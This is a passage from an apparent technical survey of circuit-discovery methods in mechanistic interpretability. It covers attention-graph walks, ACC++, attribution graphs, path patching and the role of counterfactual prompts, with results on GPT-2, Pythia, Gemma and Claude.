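To test the result, Manvi and Tajreen set the attention weights on the extracted edges to zero and rescaled the rest to sum to one. They measured the drop in the correct token's score for induction and in the logit difference for IOI. They repeated this with ten random sets of the same number of edges. They ran 100 prompts for each combination of task and model. In the table, a failure is a prompt on which removing the extracted edges did no more damage than removing random ones.

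| Task | Model | Edges kept (mean) | Drop, extracted edges | Drop, random edges | Failures per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | GPT-2 Small | 71 | 4.42 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Induction | GPT-2 Medium | 61 | 1.51 | 0.00 | 19 |
| Induction | Pythia-410M | 59 | 2.27 | 0.03 | 11 |
| IOI | GPT-2 Small | 195 | 5.30 | 0.13 | 0 |
| IOI | GPT-2 Medium | 192 | 3.06 | 0.01 | 12 |
| IOI | Pythia-410M | 169 | 5.63 | 0.01 | 0 |

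In all six cases, the extracted edges clearly matter more on average than random ones. The size of the gap is harder to interpret. As Manvi and Tajreen acknowledge, high-scoring edges hold much more attention than random edges, so part of the damage comes from removing more attention. The induction test also uses only one token's score, which would fall even if the intervention lowered every token's score.

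Another possible problem is that the walk itself excluded nothing on IOI. The method kept 195 edges in GPT-2 Small, which equals 15 for each of 13 positions, and the sentence about Mary and John has exactly 13 tokens after its first. On prompts of that length, the walk may have reached every position that had edges to keep. If so, the method amounted to keeping the 15 strongest edges at each position. That would still cut the graph to about 1.5 percent of its edges, but the reduction would come from the scores, not from tracing paths back from the answer.

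The graph also merges all the layers, so each token position has a single node. As the paper describes the walk, a hop doesn't have to use an earlier layer than the hop before it. The walk could join an edge that leaves a position in layer 2 to an edge that enters it in layer 9, although information can't travel that way. It would therefore be safer to treat the result as a set of edges than as a set of paths.

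The extracted edges only partly overlap with known circuits. For induction in GPT-2 Small, the walk nearly always found the previous-token head 4.11 and the induction heads 5.5 and 5.8, but it only sometimes found the known heads in later layers. Manvi and Tajreen conclude that the edges contain enough of a working path that removing them does damage, which is a weaker claim than saying the walk recovers the circuit.

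They suggest that the failures may occur because the walk follows a strong edge to an irrelevant token, the path needs more than four hops, or the attention doesn't matter to the answer. On GPT-2 Small induction, 5 edges per node were too few and 10 or more were enough. Searching only the late layers failed, but searching only the early layers preserved most of the gap. This fits the idea that the important routes form early, though removing strong early edges could also disturb much of what comes after.

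Manvi and Tajreen tested their method only on small models and two synthetic tasks, and they do not claim that every kept edge is necessary. They expect a search with a fixed number of edges and hops to miss more of the relevant graph as prompts get longer.

### Pruning by a threshold

A backward walk keeps the same number of edges at every node, even if one edge supplies nearly everything or a hundred edges supply a little each. The information flow routes of Ferrando and Voita use a threshold instead. Their graph has two nodes per position in each layer, one after attention and one after the MLP, and each incoming edge has an importance equal to its share of the proximity score. The search takes a threshold τ and proceeds as follows:

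1. Start with the node at the top of the residual stream, from which the model makes its prediction.
2. Look at every edge that enters the current node, and keep those with an importance above τ.
3. Add the lower ends of the kept edges to the list of nodes to visit.
4. Repeat until there are no nodes left to visit.

Because the edges run from lower nodes to higher ones, information could have followed every chain that this search produces. The importances at a node sum to one, so the threshold also limits the number of edges kept. Ferrando and Voita used τ = 0.04 to draw the routes for one IOI sentence. At that threshold, a node can keep at most 24 edges.

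The threshold applies to each edge separately, so a chain of 12 edges with shares of 0.3 would survive a threshold of 0.2, although the product of the shares is only about one in two million. Many weak edges to the same place can also disappear together. If we treat the attention weights in our small graph as shares, a threshold of 0.2 keeps p, X and the two other tokens but drops all four q's, and with them Y, the token with the largest total. The same can happen with heads, because Ferrando and Voita remove weak edges from individual heads before adding up the heads that connect the same two positions. They report that the order made no significant difference in practice.

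For IOI in GPT-2 Small, they extracted routes for many prompts and counted how often each head appeared. Most of the frequent heads were also in the circuit Wang and colleagues had found by patching, but several that appeared for nearly every prompt were not.

To find out which heads were specific to the task, they repeated the extraction on sentences with three different names, so that no name occurred twice, and subtracted the frequencies. The extra heads disappeared, which suggests they do general work that the model needs for both kinds of sentence. However, the previous-token heads, which are in the circuit, disappeared too. Subtraction therefore shows what differs between two kinds of prompt and removes any part of the mechanism that both use.

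A second task shows that the choice of comparison affects the result. Given a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should continue with a number above 32. Earlier work used sentences whose first year ends in 01 as the contrast. Ferrando and Voita found that almost the same heads were important for these sentences as for the originals. When the first year ended in 00 instead, the heads associated with comparing numbers became less important.

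They explain that a year ending in 01 still requires a comparison, since 00 would be wrong, and they take the result as evidence that patching is fragile. The explanation is not entirely convincing, because 01 rules out only one more ending than 00 does. Their own subtraction depends on the same choice of sentences, so their criticism of patching applies to it too. Without the subtraction, their method needs no contrasting prompts, so they could also run it on 1,000 ordinary sentences in Llama 2. Heads that attend to the previous token were among the most important in their layers in that run, so it is less surprising that such heads appear in the routes for almost any task.

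### Masking one route at a time

The searches so far choose edges by a score and test them afterwards, if at all. *Represented Is Not Computed* (Darade and Thorat, May 2026) describes a search that also works backwards from the answer, but chooses edges by how much damage removing them causes. This makes it an interventional method, even though the graph consists of attention between positions.

They trained small transformers on an arithmetic task. The model receives a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and must give that digit of N when written in base B. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, for example, the answer is 15. The model writes every answer as two decimal digits, so the search starts from two output positions:

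1. For each earlier position that an output position could attend to, block that attention in layer 0, then in layers 0 and 1, then in layers 0 to 2, and so on, leaving everything else intact. Measure accuracy each time.
2. Keep the connection if the first drop in accuracy exceeds 2 percentage points. Extend it to further layers while each causes an additional drop of more than 20 percent of the first one, and stop after two layers in a row fail this test.
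3. Treat each earlier position kept in this way as a new destination, and repeat.
4. Block all the connections that the search did not keep, and measure accuracy on new examples.

With only the remaining connections, the three trained models gave the right answer in 93.40 percent of cases on average, compared with 99.83 percent when intact. These connections made up 28.33 percent of the possible connections between positions, and of the 18 found in at least one model, 17 were found in all three. N, B and D mostly reached the output positions by separate routes and were combined only there.

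Darade and Thorat call the result sufficient but do not claim that it is minimal or unique. Testing connections one at a time can easily miss those that can substitute for one another. In our small graph, blocking the attention to q1 and rescaling the rest lowers the total for Y only from 0.40 to 0.33. If that drop is too small to count, the search will discard each of the four q's in turn, although losing all four would remove Y completely. The last step of the procedure guards against this by blocking all the discarded connections at once. The fall of about six percentage points shows that together they mattered a little.

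The search also can't identify which head is responsible, because it works with whole connections between positions. Nor does it show what information a connection carries. Darade and Thorat tested this separately by replacing the keys and values that the output positions read from D with those from another prompt. When the other prompt differed only in N or only in B, the answer never changed. When it differed only in D, the model gave the other prompt's answer 99.84 percent of the time. The route therefore carried the digit position and not N/Bᴰ, an intermediate step in the obvious formula for the answer, even though the activations at the position of D contained enough information to estimate N/Bᴰ.

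## Tracing what makes a head attend

Most of the scores and searches so far treat attention weights as fixed numbers, so they cannot explain why a head attended where it did. For example, on "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", the induction head attends to the first "ley" because of a mark that the previous-token head added to the key there. If we delete the mark but hold the attention weights fixed, the induction head still attends to "ley" and copies it. These methods therefore credit the previous-token head only for whatever part of its output the induction head copies, which may be almost nothing, even though the induction head needs the mark to attend to "ley" when the model runs normally.

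### Splitting the attention score

To explain an attention weight, we have to look at the score behind it. Leaving out bias terms, the score for a head that attends from a destination token d to a source token s is

score_ds = x_dᵀ Ω x_s, where Ω = W_Q W_Kᵀ

Here x_d and x_s are the head's inputs at the two positions, and W_Q and W_K are its query and key matrices. The head divides the scores by a constant and applies softmax to get the attention weights.

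Each input is a sum of the outputs of earlier components, so the attention score is a sum over pairs of outputs, one at the destination and one at the source. A head in layer 9 of GPT-2 Small has 118 components below it, counting the embedding, which gives 13,924 pairs. An output at one position affects the score only in combination with an output at the other. For example, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which splits weight matrices into small parts, describes a part of a query matrix that responds strongly to forms of "to be". That part affects the model only when an earlier token's key contains something it matches.

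One way to avoid listing all the pairs is to split one side at a time. UNPACK, a single-pass method from *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026), does this. It starts with each component's contribution to the answer's logit and works backwards. At each head, it divides the credit among the source positions, splits each position's share equally among the key, the query and the value, and passes the parts on to the components that wrote them.

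They tested it on 100 IOI prompts in GPT-2 Small. When they traced back from the Induction Heads' keys, the Previous Token Heads appeared in 98 percent of the traces, with a median rank of 3 among earlier heads. The S-Inhibition Heads appeared in every trace from the Name Movers' queries, with a median rank of 1, but in only 48 percent of the traces from the Name Movers' keys.

These rankings exclude heads in layer 0, which received a lot of credit on every prompt. On sentences in which no name repeats, heads from the known circuit in layers 2 to 6 appeared much less often, but the layer-0 components hardly changed. Chen and colleagues conclude that a large contribution does not imply a causal effect. They needed the sentences without repeated names to tell the two kinds of component apart, which removes some of the convenience of a single-pass method.

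### Attention-causal communication

Almost every earlier head writes at least a little into a later head's query or key, so a list of contributors is usually long. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, shortened it with the singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix into simple parts:

Ω = Σ_k σ_k u_k v_kᵀ

We can think of each term as a channel that multiplies the destination vector's component along u_k, the source vector's component along v_k, and a strength σ_k. A head in GPT-2 Small has 64 channels. On IOI, Franco and Crovella found that a few large positive terms, typically 20 or fewer and often just two or three, usually accounted for the whole score. The other terms added up to zero or less.

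The channels are computed from the weights alone, so a given channel may not correspond to a concept. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) uses a different method to look for interpretable parts of the same space.

*Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) turns the decomposition into a causal question. Its method, attention-causal communication (ACC), searches for the smallest set of components and channels such that the head would not have attended to the token if those components had not written to those channels. Softmax makes this hard to calculate, so the paper replaces it with a linear quantity called relative attention. *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, also by Franco and Crovella, defines relative attention as the token's score minus the average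 score of the other tokens. ACC keeps the fewest components and channels that account for all of the relative attention.

The successor, ACC++, works with the actual attention weight. Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, describe the following procedure:

1. Start with the components that directly affect the answer's logit. For each attention head among them, take a pair of tokens d and s where the head attends strongly from d to s.
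2. Write the score as x_dᵀ Ω x_s and decompose Ω into channels.
3. Split the output of every earlier component along the channels. What one component writes to one channel is a candidate signal. A layer-9 head in GPT-2 Small has about 7,500 candidates on each side.
4. Calculate how much each candidate adds to the score of every token that the head could attend to, not only s.
5. Rank the candidates by integrated gradients, which averages a candidate's effect on the attention weight while all the scores grow from zero to their real values.
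6. Remove the highest-ranked candidate and recalculate the attention weight. Repeat until the weight falls below a threshold τ. The removed candidates are the signals.
7. Move to the components that wrote these signals, and repeat from step 2 for each attention head among them.

Steps 3 to 6 run separately for the destination and the source. On the source side, removing a candidate removes it from every token the head could attend to.

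For candidate i, the ranking score in step 5 is

IG_i = ∫₀¹ p_s(t) (C_is − Σ_j C_ij p_j(t)) dt

where C_ij is what the candidate adds to the score of token j, and p_j(t) is the attention weight on token j when all the scores are at a fraction t of their real values. The bracket compares what the candidate adds to s with the weighted average of what it adds to all the tokens. A candidate that raises every score equally gets zero, because it leaves the weights unchanged.

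Franco and colleagues set τ = k/d, where d is here the number of tokens available to the head, and used k = 2.5 for IOI. The head therefore stops counting as attending to s when its weight on s drops below 2.5 times an even share (1/d).

Suppose a head can attend to ten tokens, so τ is 0.25, and only three candidates affect its scores:

| Candidate | Adds to the score of s | Adds to each other score | Integrated gradients |
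|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | **0.57** |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.19 |
| C | **4** | 4 | 0 |

The weight on s starts at 0.86. C adds the most to the score of s, but removing it would not change the weight. ACC++ removes A, the weight drops to 0.23, and the search stops. The original ACC would keep both A and B, because it must account for the full score gap of 4 between s and the other tokens.

### What the traces show

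The change made the graphs much smaller. For IOI in Google's Gemma-2 2B, the graphs had 87 nodes with ACC++, compared with 688 with the original version. Most of the signals used a single channel.

Franco and colleagues also compared the traces with published circuits for IOI, continuing a range of years, and choosing a gendered pronoun. The smaller graphs matched these circuits about as well as the original ACC did, and were broadly consistent with the results of patching-based searches. This agreement is reassuring but a limited test, because the published circuits are averages over many prompts, while each ACC++ trace describes one prompt and the traces differ between sentence templates.

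The signals are more informative than a list of heads if people can interpret them. For each signal, Franco and colleagues collected the 40 pairs of tokens that matched it best in a sample of 10,000 texts, and a language model wrote a short description of them. A second model then judged whether the description fitted each pair in a mix of 20 of these and 20 random ones. The researchers counted a signal as interpretable if the description fitted its own pairs significantly more often than the random ones. By this test, 63, 50 and 31 percent of the signals were interpretable in the three models studied.

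This is a fairly low bar, since a vague or incomplete description can still beat chance. Some descriptions are still useful, however. On the prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", Name Mover 9.9 receives a signal from S-Inhibition Head 8.6 described as "the second element in a parallel pair or sequence". The signal's best examples include the "2" of "arr2" in a line of code that lists "arr1, arr2". This fits Wang and colleagues' earlier finding that S-Inhibition Heads mainly send information about position.

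Step 6 shows that the attention weight would fall below the threshold without the selected signals, if the rest of the head's input stayed the same. This is stronger causal evidence than a large contribution, but it doesn't show that the signals affect the model's answer. A head might attend to "Mary" because of a signal and still add nothing the model needs, or a backup head might do the same job. When Franco and colleagues removed or amplified signals in GPT-2 Small and other models, performance on IOI changed much more than it did with random signals. So at least some of the signals matter for the answer, but these experiments don't validate every edge in every trace.

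Choosing the threshold also takes judgement. In the models examined, the distribution of attention weights bends between 1.5 and 2.5 times an even share, and a lower threshold gives larger graphs. The search may not find the smallest possible set, because it ranks the candidates once and does not update the ranking as it removes them.

A larger gap is that ACC++ does not analyze the inside of MLPs. If an MLP wrote a signal, the trace records the MLP but not what caused it to write that signal. ACC++ also traces only the signals that direct attention, not the origin of the content that a head moved. The graphs in the previous sections mostly trace that content and not the signals that direct attention.

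### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's attribution graphs break down the MLPs but originally had the same problem with attention. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a substitute for a model's MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder, that computes with features. Only a small fraction of the features are active on any token, and many correspond to a recognisable concept. The nodes of an attribution graph are the features active on one prompt, the input tokens, the possible outputs, and error nodes for whatever the substitute fails to reproduce. The edges are the nodes' linear effects on one another, which are well defined only because the method holds attention weights fixed.

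Ameisen and colleagues made a graph of how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I ...". The graph connected features for "Sally" directly to the answer "Sally", but did not show how the second "Aunt" led the model to "Sally". They described this as a kind of regression, because earlier work on small models had already explained induction. They found many prompts on which the omission made their graphs "essentially useless".

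Four months later, in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) added a way to trace what makes a head attend. They trained sparse autoencoders at every layer to break the residual stream into features. They could then write an attention score as a sum over pairs of features, one on the query side and one on the key side, and list the largest terms. They also calculated how much each head contributed to each edge in the graph, which shows which heads' scores to examine.

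On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the important heads matched general features for names and features for the name of an aunt or uncle. When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle features from the keys at "Sally" in roughly 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads, Claude predicted generic aunt names instead of "Sally". They needed to change that many heads partly because other heads compensated. When they froze the attention of all other heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough.

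They also found heads that moved "Aunt" to the first "Sally", as previous-token heads should. These heads attended partly by content, because queries for first names matched keys for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr.". However, the analysis left out positional information, so it does not show how much position and content each mattered.

In another case, the answer depended almost entirely on which heads attended. Claude had to say whether a banana is yellow or, in a second version, whether it is red. In both versions, the graph traced the answer to fairly generic features on "banana", with no clear difference between the versions. But different heads carried the information. One group attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and another group did so when they didn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in these heads' queries, without changing the text, flipped the answer from "Yes"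 to "No".

This method gives a much fuller account of a prompt than ACC++ because it follows both the content and the attention. But it needs a trained dictionary of features for every layer, whereas ACC++ needs only the model's weights and one forward pass. It also explains only one token's score at a time, so a researcher has to inspect the other tokens' scores by hand to find out why a head did not attend elsewhere. ACC++ includes the competition between tokens in its ranking.

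Sparse autoencoder errors can also hide the key step. Kamath and colleagues asked Claude in what year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options. They found that the heads responsible for the choice attended to option B (1945) because of "correct answer" features there, and moving these features to another option changed the answer. But they could not fully trace how the model computed that 1945 was correct, because error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens.

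## Path patching

ACC++ and similar methods can show why a head attended to a token, but not whether the answer depended on that attention. Path patching tests this by replacing one component's output, along chosen routes only, with the output it would have produced on a counterfactual prompt, and measuring how the answer changes.

Ordinary activation patching replaces a component's output for everything that comes later, so it mixes direct and indirect effects. In one model, head A might affect the answer only through head B. In another, A might affect the answer directly, while B reads A's output and strengthens the signal. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that ordinary patching gives the same result in both cases. Path patching separates them, because A affects the answer directly only in the second case.

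### From a sender to its receivers

Wang and colleagues introduced the method to find the IOI circuit. The sender is one attention head. The receivers are the queries, keys or values of later heads, or the final residual stream. The counterfactual prompt is the same sentence with three unrelated names, so that no name occurs twice. The procedure takes four forward passes:

1. Run the model on the counterfactual prompt and store all activations.
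2. Run it on the original prompt and store all activations.
3. Run the original prompt again. Give the sender its output from pass 1 and freeze every other head at its output from pass 2, but recompute the MLPs and layer normalisation. Record the values that the receivers would now have.
4. Run the original prompt once more with nothing frozen, but set the receivers to the recorded values. Compare the logit difference with that of pass 2.

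Freezing the heads in pass 3 blocks every route from the sender that goes through another head. Routes through MLPs stay open, so a "direct" effect means one with no other head in between. In pass 4, the model recomputes everything after the receivers, so the result includes effects along all routes from the receivers to the output.

Wang and colleagues averaged the results over more than 200 pairs of prompts. Once the first two passes are stored, each sender needs up to two more, so testing all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small against one set of receivers takes up to 288 more passes per pair. *APP* (2025) reduces this number by pruning heads first.

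"Interpretability in the Wild" used path patching to work backwards from the model's output. With the final residual stream as the receiver, patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference, which identified them as Name Movers. With the Name Movers' queries as receivers, patching identified four S-Inhibition Heads, and patching all four together moved the Name Movers' attention towards the first "John". Patching into the S-Inhibition Heads' values then identified the Induction and Duplicate Token Heads, and patching into the Induction Heads' keys identified the Previous Token Heads. Using queries, keys or values as receivers showed which of these the earlier heads acted through.

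Freezing also prevents backup heads from masking a Name Mover's direct effect. But Wang and colleagues found the backup heads only by removing the Name Movers and repeating the first step.

In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) also treated MLPs as senders and receivers. Their counterfactual changed the first year in the greater-than sentences described earlier, for example from 1732 to 1701. MLPs 8 to 11 and head 9.1 had the largest direct effects on the answer. To find out what MLP 10 relied on, they patched two paths at once from each earlier component, one through MLP 10 straight to the logits and one through MLP 10 and then MLP 11. They concluded that heads in layers 5 to 9 bring the first year to the end of the sentence, where the MLPs raise the probability of later years.

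The circuit was checked by giving the counterfactual input to everything outside it. This lowered the probability of valid years minus that of invalid years only from 81.7 to 72.7 percent. Giving the counterfactual input to the circuit instead lowered the difference to −36.6 percent.

### Testing a set of paths

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2023) turned the method into a general test. A hypothesis is a set of paths from input to output that are claimed to matter for a behaviour. To test it, we send the original input along those paths and a counterfactual input along all the others. Paths in a network share nodes, so we first copy the shared nodes until the graph is a tree in which each path has its own input.

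Take a network with two layers, where each layer adds its output to the residual stream:

G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each path. The tree gives each appearance its own variable:

G_T(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

To test the hypothesis that the second layer does not use the first layer's output, we set x₃ to the counterfactual input and the other three to the original input. If the hypothesis is right, the model's output stays the same. Patching an edge in the ordinary graph is less specific, because it changes every path that uses the edge.

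Let x_r be the original input, x_c the counterfactual input, and G_H the output with x_r on the important paths and x_c on the rest. The average unexplained effect (AUE) of a hypothesis H and the average total effect (ATE) are

AUE(H) = E[δ(G(x_r), G_H(x_r, x_c))]

ATE = E[δ(G(x_r), G(x_c))]

where E is an average over pairs of inputs and δ measures the difference between two outputs. Then

proportion explained = (1 − AUE(H) / ATE) × 100%

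A hypothesis with no important paths explains 0 percent and one with every path explains 100 percent. A misleading hypothesis can score below zero.

All the unimportant paths receive the same counterfactual input. This saves computation and preserves cancellation between paths. If one path adds a quantity and another subtracts it, the two together don't matter, but giving them different counterfactual inputs would make them appear to matter.

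A high score shows that the chosen paths are sufficient, but they may be incomplete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of several identical components whose majority vote determines the output. Any majority of them would get a perfect score, although the model also uses the rest.

### How much the short induction path explains

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used this test on induction, which is standardly explained by a very short path. Their model had two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. Head 0.0 was a previous-token head, and heads 1.5 and 1.6 were induction heads. They ran the model on 100,000 passages of ordinary web text and measured the absolute change in loss (the penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability) at each token. Treating every path through the two induction heads as unimportant changed the loss by 0.702 on average, and they set this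 result as 0 percent on their scale.

The first hypothesis was the textbook one. In "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", an induction head's query depends only on the second "Durs", its value only on the first "ley", and its key only on what the previous-token head wrote there. This explained 28.2 percent of the two heads' effect. They then added paths in three rounds:

| Hypothesis | What it adds | Proportion explained |
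|---|---|---|
| Initial | The textbook paths | 28.2% |
| Positional | Routes through the other first-layer heads, from the same token positions | 48.6% |
| Long | Earlier tokens, so that the match can cover the last three | 55.2% |
| Final | Routes from the attended token itself to the key of head 1.5 | 73.5% |

The three parts of the textbook explanation did better when tested separately, at 64.1 percent for the value, 48.7 for the query and 53.3 for the key. Adding the positional paths raised the value to 86.2 percent and the query to 72.6, but the key only to 55.8, so the key seemed to depend on more than the previous token. One first-layer head attended to several recent tokens, which would let the model match a longer phrase before copying what followed it.

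To find what was still missing from the hypothesis, they looked at individual tokens where patching had raised the loss. Many were repeated names, such as "Newport". Head 1.5 seemed to favour some tokens because they had appeared before, whether or not the preceding words matched. Before the final paths were added, the hypothesis explained about 76 percent of the effect on tokens where induction helps, but only 46 percent on repeats of less common tokens.

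The test behind the 28.2 percent figure used ordinary text, where these heads also do other things, and it counted every change in loss as an error, including improvements. The figure therefore does not mean that the textbook mechanism usually fails on repeated sequences, but it does show that a short path can be correct and still leave out most of what its heads do.

The first refinement gave the largest gain for the least effort. It added more heads between the token positions already on the path, without adding new positions, and explained another 20 percentage points. For someone with a short path from a single-pass search, the obvious next step would be to add the parallel heads and test again. However, this evidence comes from one very small model, and a model with MLPs and many more layers can depart from the textbook path in far more ways.

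### Removing one path at a time

Writing hypotheses by hand takes a lot of work. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, automated the search with a method called Isolating Path Effects, which changes one complete path and leaves every other path alone. Suppose a path runs from component a through b and c to the output. Let f be what each component computes and u its normal input. To remove the path, calculate

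Δ_a = −f_a(u_a)

Δ_b = f_b(u_b + Δ_a) − f_b(u_b)

Δ_c = f_c(u_c + Δ_b) − f_c(u_c)

and add Δ_c to the final residual stream. To replace the path's effect with a counterfactual one, start with Δ_a = f_a(u_a′) − f_a(u_a), where u_a′ is the counterfactual input. Only the components on the path have to run again. In the procedure of Wang and colleagues, by contrast, a change to a receiver spreads along every route above it.

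The search starts at the logits and extends paths backwards, dropping any partial path whose effect is below a threshold. This assumes that no extension has a larger effect than the partial path itself. The assumption can fail when a strong positive and a strong negative extension cancel, so the search can miss important paths.

For IOI in GPT-2 Small, the method found 97.5 percent of the components in the known circuit but only 47.6 percent of its edges. These figures measure only how much of the known circuit it recovered, and a low enough threshold would recover everything. On a shared benchmark where higher is better and a random ranking scored 0.25, replacing paths scored 2.24, removing paths 0.72, and patching edges one at a time 2.30. On the larger model Qwen-2.5, replacing paths scored 0.35 and edge patching 1.21. Brunello and colleagues think the search found too few edges there.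 A lower threshold would find more, but the computation required grows exponentially as the threshold falls.

A more basic problem is that the effect of one path can depend on the others. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that computes a + b − ab. Each input has a direct path to the output and a path through the product. When both inputs are 1 and the baseline is 0, the output is 1:

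| Path | Effect of removing only this path | Effect of keeping only this path | Path contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, direct | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a, through the product | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| b, through the product | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| b, direct | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 0 | 2 | **1** |

Removing either product path removes the whole product, so the first column includes it twice. The second column omits it because the product is zero when only one input is present. The path contributions split the product evenly between the two paths and add up to the output.

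In practice, a path's contribution may often be close to the effect of patching it. In a network that classifies digits, Liu and colleagues patched each of the 100 strongest paths through one neuron along with random sets of other paths. The contributions stayed close to the patching effects, although those effects varied considerably depending on which other paths were patched.

### Skill paths

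Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Path*, extract paths from circuits that another method has already found. They argue that a circuit for induction, for example, also contains parts that handle whatever else is in the text. Their method has three steps:

1. Split each layer of GPT-2 Small into 29 parts that add up to the layer's output, including one for each head and one for each head followed by the MLP.
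2. Use ACDC to prune the resulting graph separately for each group of ten samples, which gives many circuits instead of one.
3. Repeat the pruning on two altered versions of each text. One keeps the background but not the skill, and the other keeps only what the last token alone would predict. Score each path by the share of samples in which it appears for the original text but for neither altered version, and keep the paths above a threshold.

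The MLP makes the first step difficult because it applies a nonlinear function to a sum. Chen, Yang and colleagues add a compensation term:

mlp(attn(x) + x) = mlp(attn(x)) + mlp(x) + Cps(x)

This equation is always true because Cps is defined as whatever is left over. But the skill paths exclude the compensation terms, which contain any effect that needs both inputs together, like the product in the example above.

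On induction samples, the model never produced its original answer with the 466 induction paths removed, but it still did so 29 percent of the time with 500 random paths removed. The induction paths matter, but the test does not show that they are specific to induction, because removing the paths for any of the six skills and tasks tested destroyed performance on all the others too. This is consistent with the claim that complex skills contain simpler ones, but it would also happen if every set included paths that the model needs for almost any text.

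The overlap between skills is better evidence. About 74 percent of the edges in the induction paths also appeared in the previous-token paths, compared with 19 percent for the original ACDC circuits. Still, skill paths can't reproduce the model's full output because the method deliberately removes the background, so researchers can't check them by running the circuit alone. Chen, Yang and colleagues tested them only on GPT-2 Small.

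### What the counterfactual decides

Most of these results depend on the choice of counterfactual prompt, which is why Ferrando and Voita call patching fragile. In their greater-than comparison, described earlier, the important heads were nearly the same when the first year ended in 01 but changed when it ended in 00.

Ferrando and Voita take the 01 result to contradict the original study, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. They relied on counts of heads in their own routes and did not rerun the patching experiment. Hanna and colleagues expected the model to keep comparing years in the 01 sentences. A component that normally favours years after 32 would then favour years after 01, and patching that output into the original sentence would cause errors. A head can be equally active on both prompts but carry different information, and patching detects that difference.

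Tokenization is a separate problem for the 00 contrast. GPT-2's tokenizer normally encodes "1700" as a single token, so the token "17" would not be followed by "00" in ordinary text. Hanna and colleagues excluded such years for that reason. Changing the ending to 00 therefore either creates an unnatural input or shortens the prompt by a token, and either change could have made the heads less important.

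The more general reply to Ferrando and Voita is that the counterfactual defines the question. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice answers, states that it "essentially defines the task". Heimersheim and Nanda explain that patching finds whatever handles the difference between two prompts. If we replace "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of", we can find components that distinguish the two people, but not those that recognise a political leader or expect a country as the answer. They list several changes for IOI. For the sentence "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", these include:

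| Names in the counterfactual | What differs from the original |
|---|---|
| Alice and Bob … Alice | The names, but not their pattern |
| John and Mary … Mary | Which name is the answer, and its position |
| Mary and John … Mary | Which name is the answer, but not its position |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | All the names, and whether one is repeated |

Wang and colleagues used such differences to find out what information the S-Inhibition Heads send, by patching in these heads' outputs from altered sentences. When the altered sentences had random names in the same positions, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. When they kept the same repeated name but swapped the first two names, it fell to −0.99. Separating the effect of the name from that of its position required more than one counterfactual.

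Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give another example using prompts such as "The organization estimates that 50-", which GPT-2 Small usually continues with a number. Adding noise to the input of head 5.6 lowered the probability of a number from 88.1 to 82.5 percent. Patching in the head's output for a different number left that probability at 88.0 percent. The head probably helps detect that the prompt contains a number, so it matters for explaining why the model predicts a number, but much less for explaining why it predicts a particular one.

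This reply answers the charge that patching results are arbitrary, but researchers can still be wrong about which question they have asked. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of ordinary activation patching. Noising puts a head's counterfactual output into the original run, and denoising puts its original output into the counterfactual run. Their effects can differ greatly in size. Noising Name Mover 9.9 lowered the logit difference by only 0.29, while denoising it raised the difference by 2.58.

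The agreement between the two rankings of heads depended on the counterfactual. In GPT-2 Small, their rank correlation on IOI was 0.919 when the counterfactual swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used three random names. In GPT-2 Medium, the correlation with random names was only 0.15. The swap also hid part of the known circuit, placing all four Induction Heads outside the top 26 in the noising ranking, although one of them, 5.5, ranked second with three random names. This is probably because a name is still repeated after the swap, so the heads that detect repetition change less.

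Different counterfactuals can lead to the same mechanism. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) reports a test of four kinds on protein sequence models, which also use induction to detect repeats. All four recovered a shared core of components, and the choice of counterfactual affected the circuit's size more than its mechanism. But all four disrupted the same repetition. Counterfactuals that change different properties, as in the IOI table, would probably give less similar results.

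Benchmarks fix the choice of counterfactual in advance. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) explains that each prompt in the shared benchmark comes with its own counterfactual, so all methods are tested on the same contrasts. This makes the scores comparable, but a high score applies only to those contrasts.

So calling patching "fragile" seems too strong, but Ferrando and Voita are right that someone has to design the contrast, which limits patching to behaviours that have a good contrast. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend making small changes to the prompt when exploring, to see what each component tracks. To confirm a circuit, they recommend using a wide range of prompts that together change every variable the circuit is supposed to use.

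## Automated edge discovery by removal, gradients and learned masks

With path patching, a researcher has to choose each sender, each receiver and where to look next. The methods in this section automate those choices. They need only a component graph, prompts with matching counterfactuals, and a measure of the model's output. One family removes edges one at a time, another estimates the effect of every removal from gradients, and a third trains a mask over all the edges at once.

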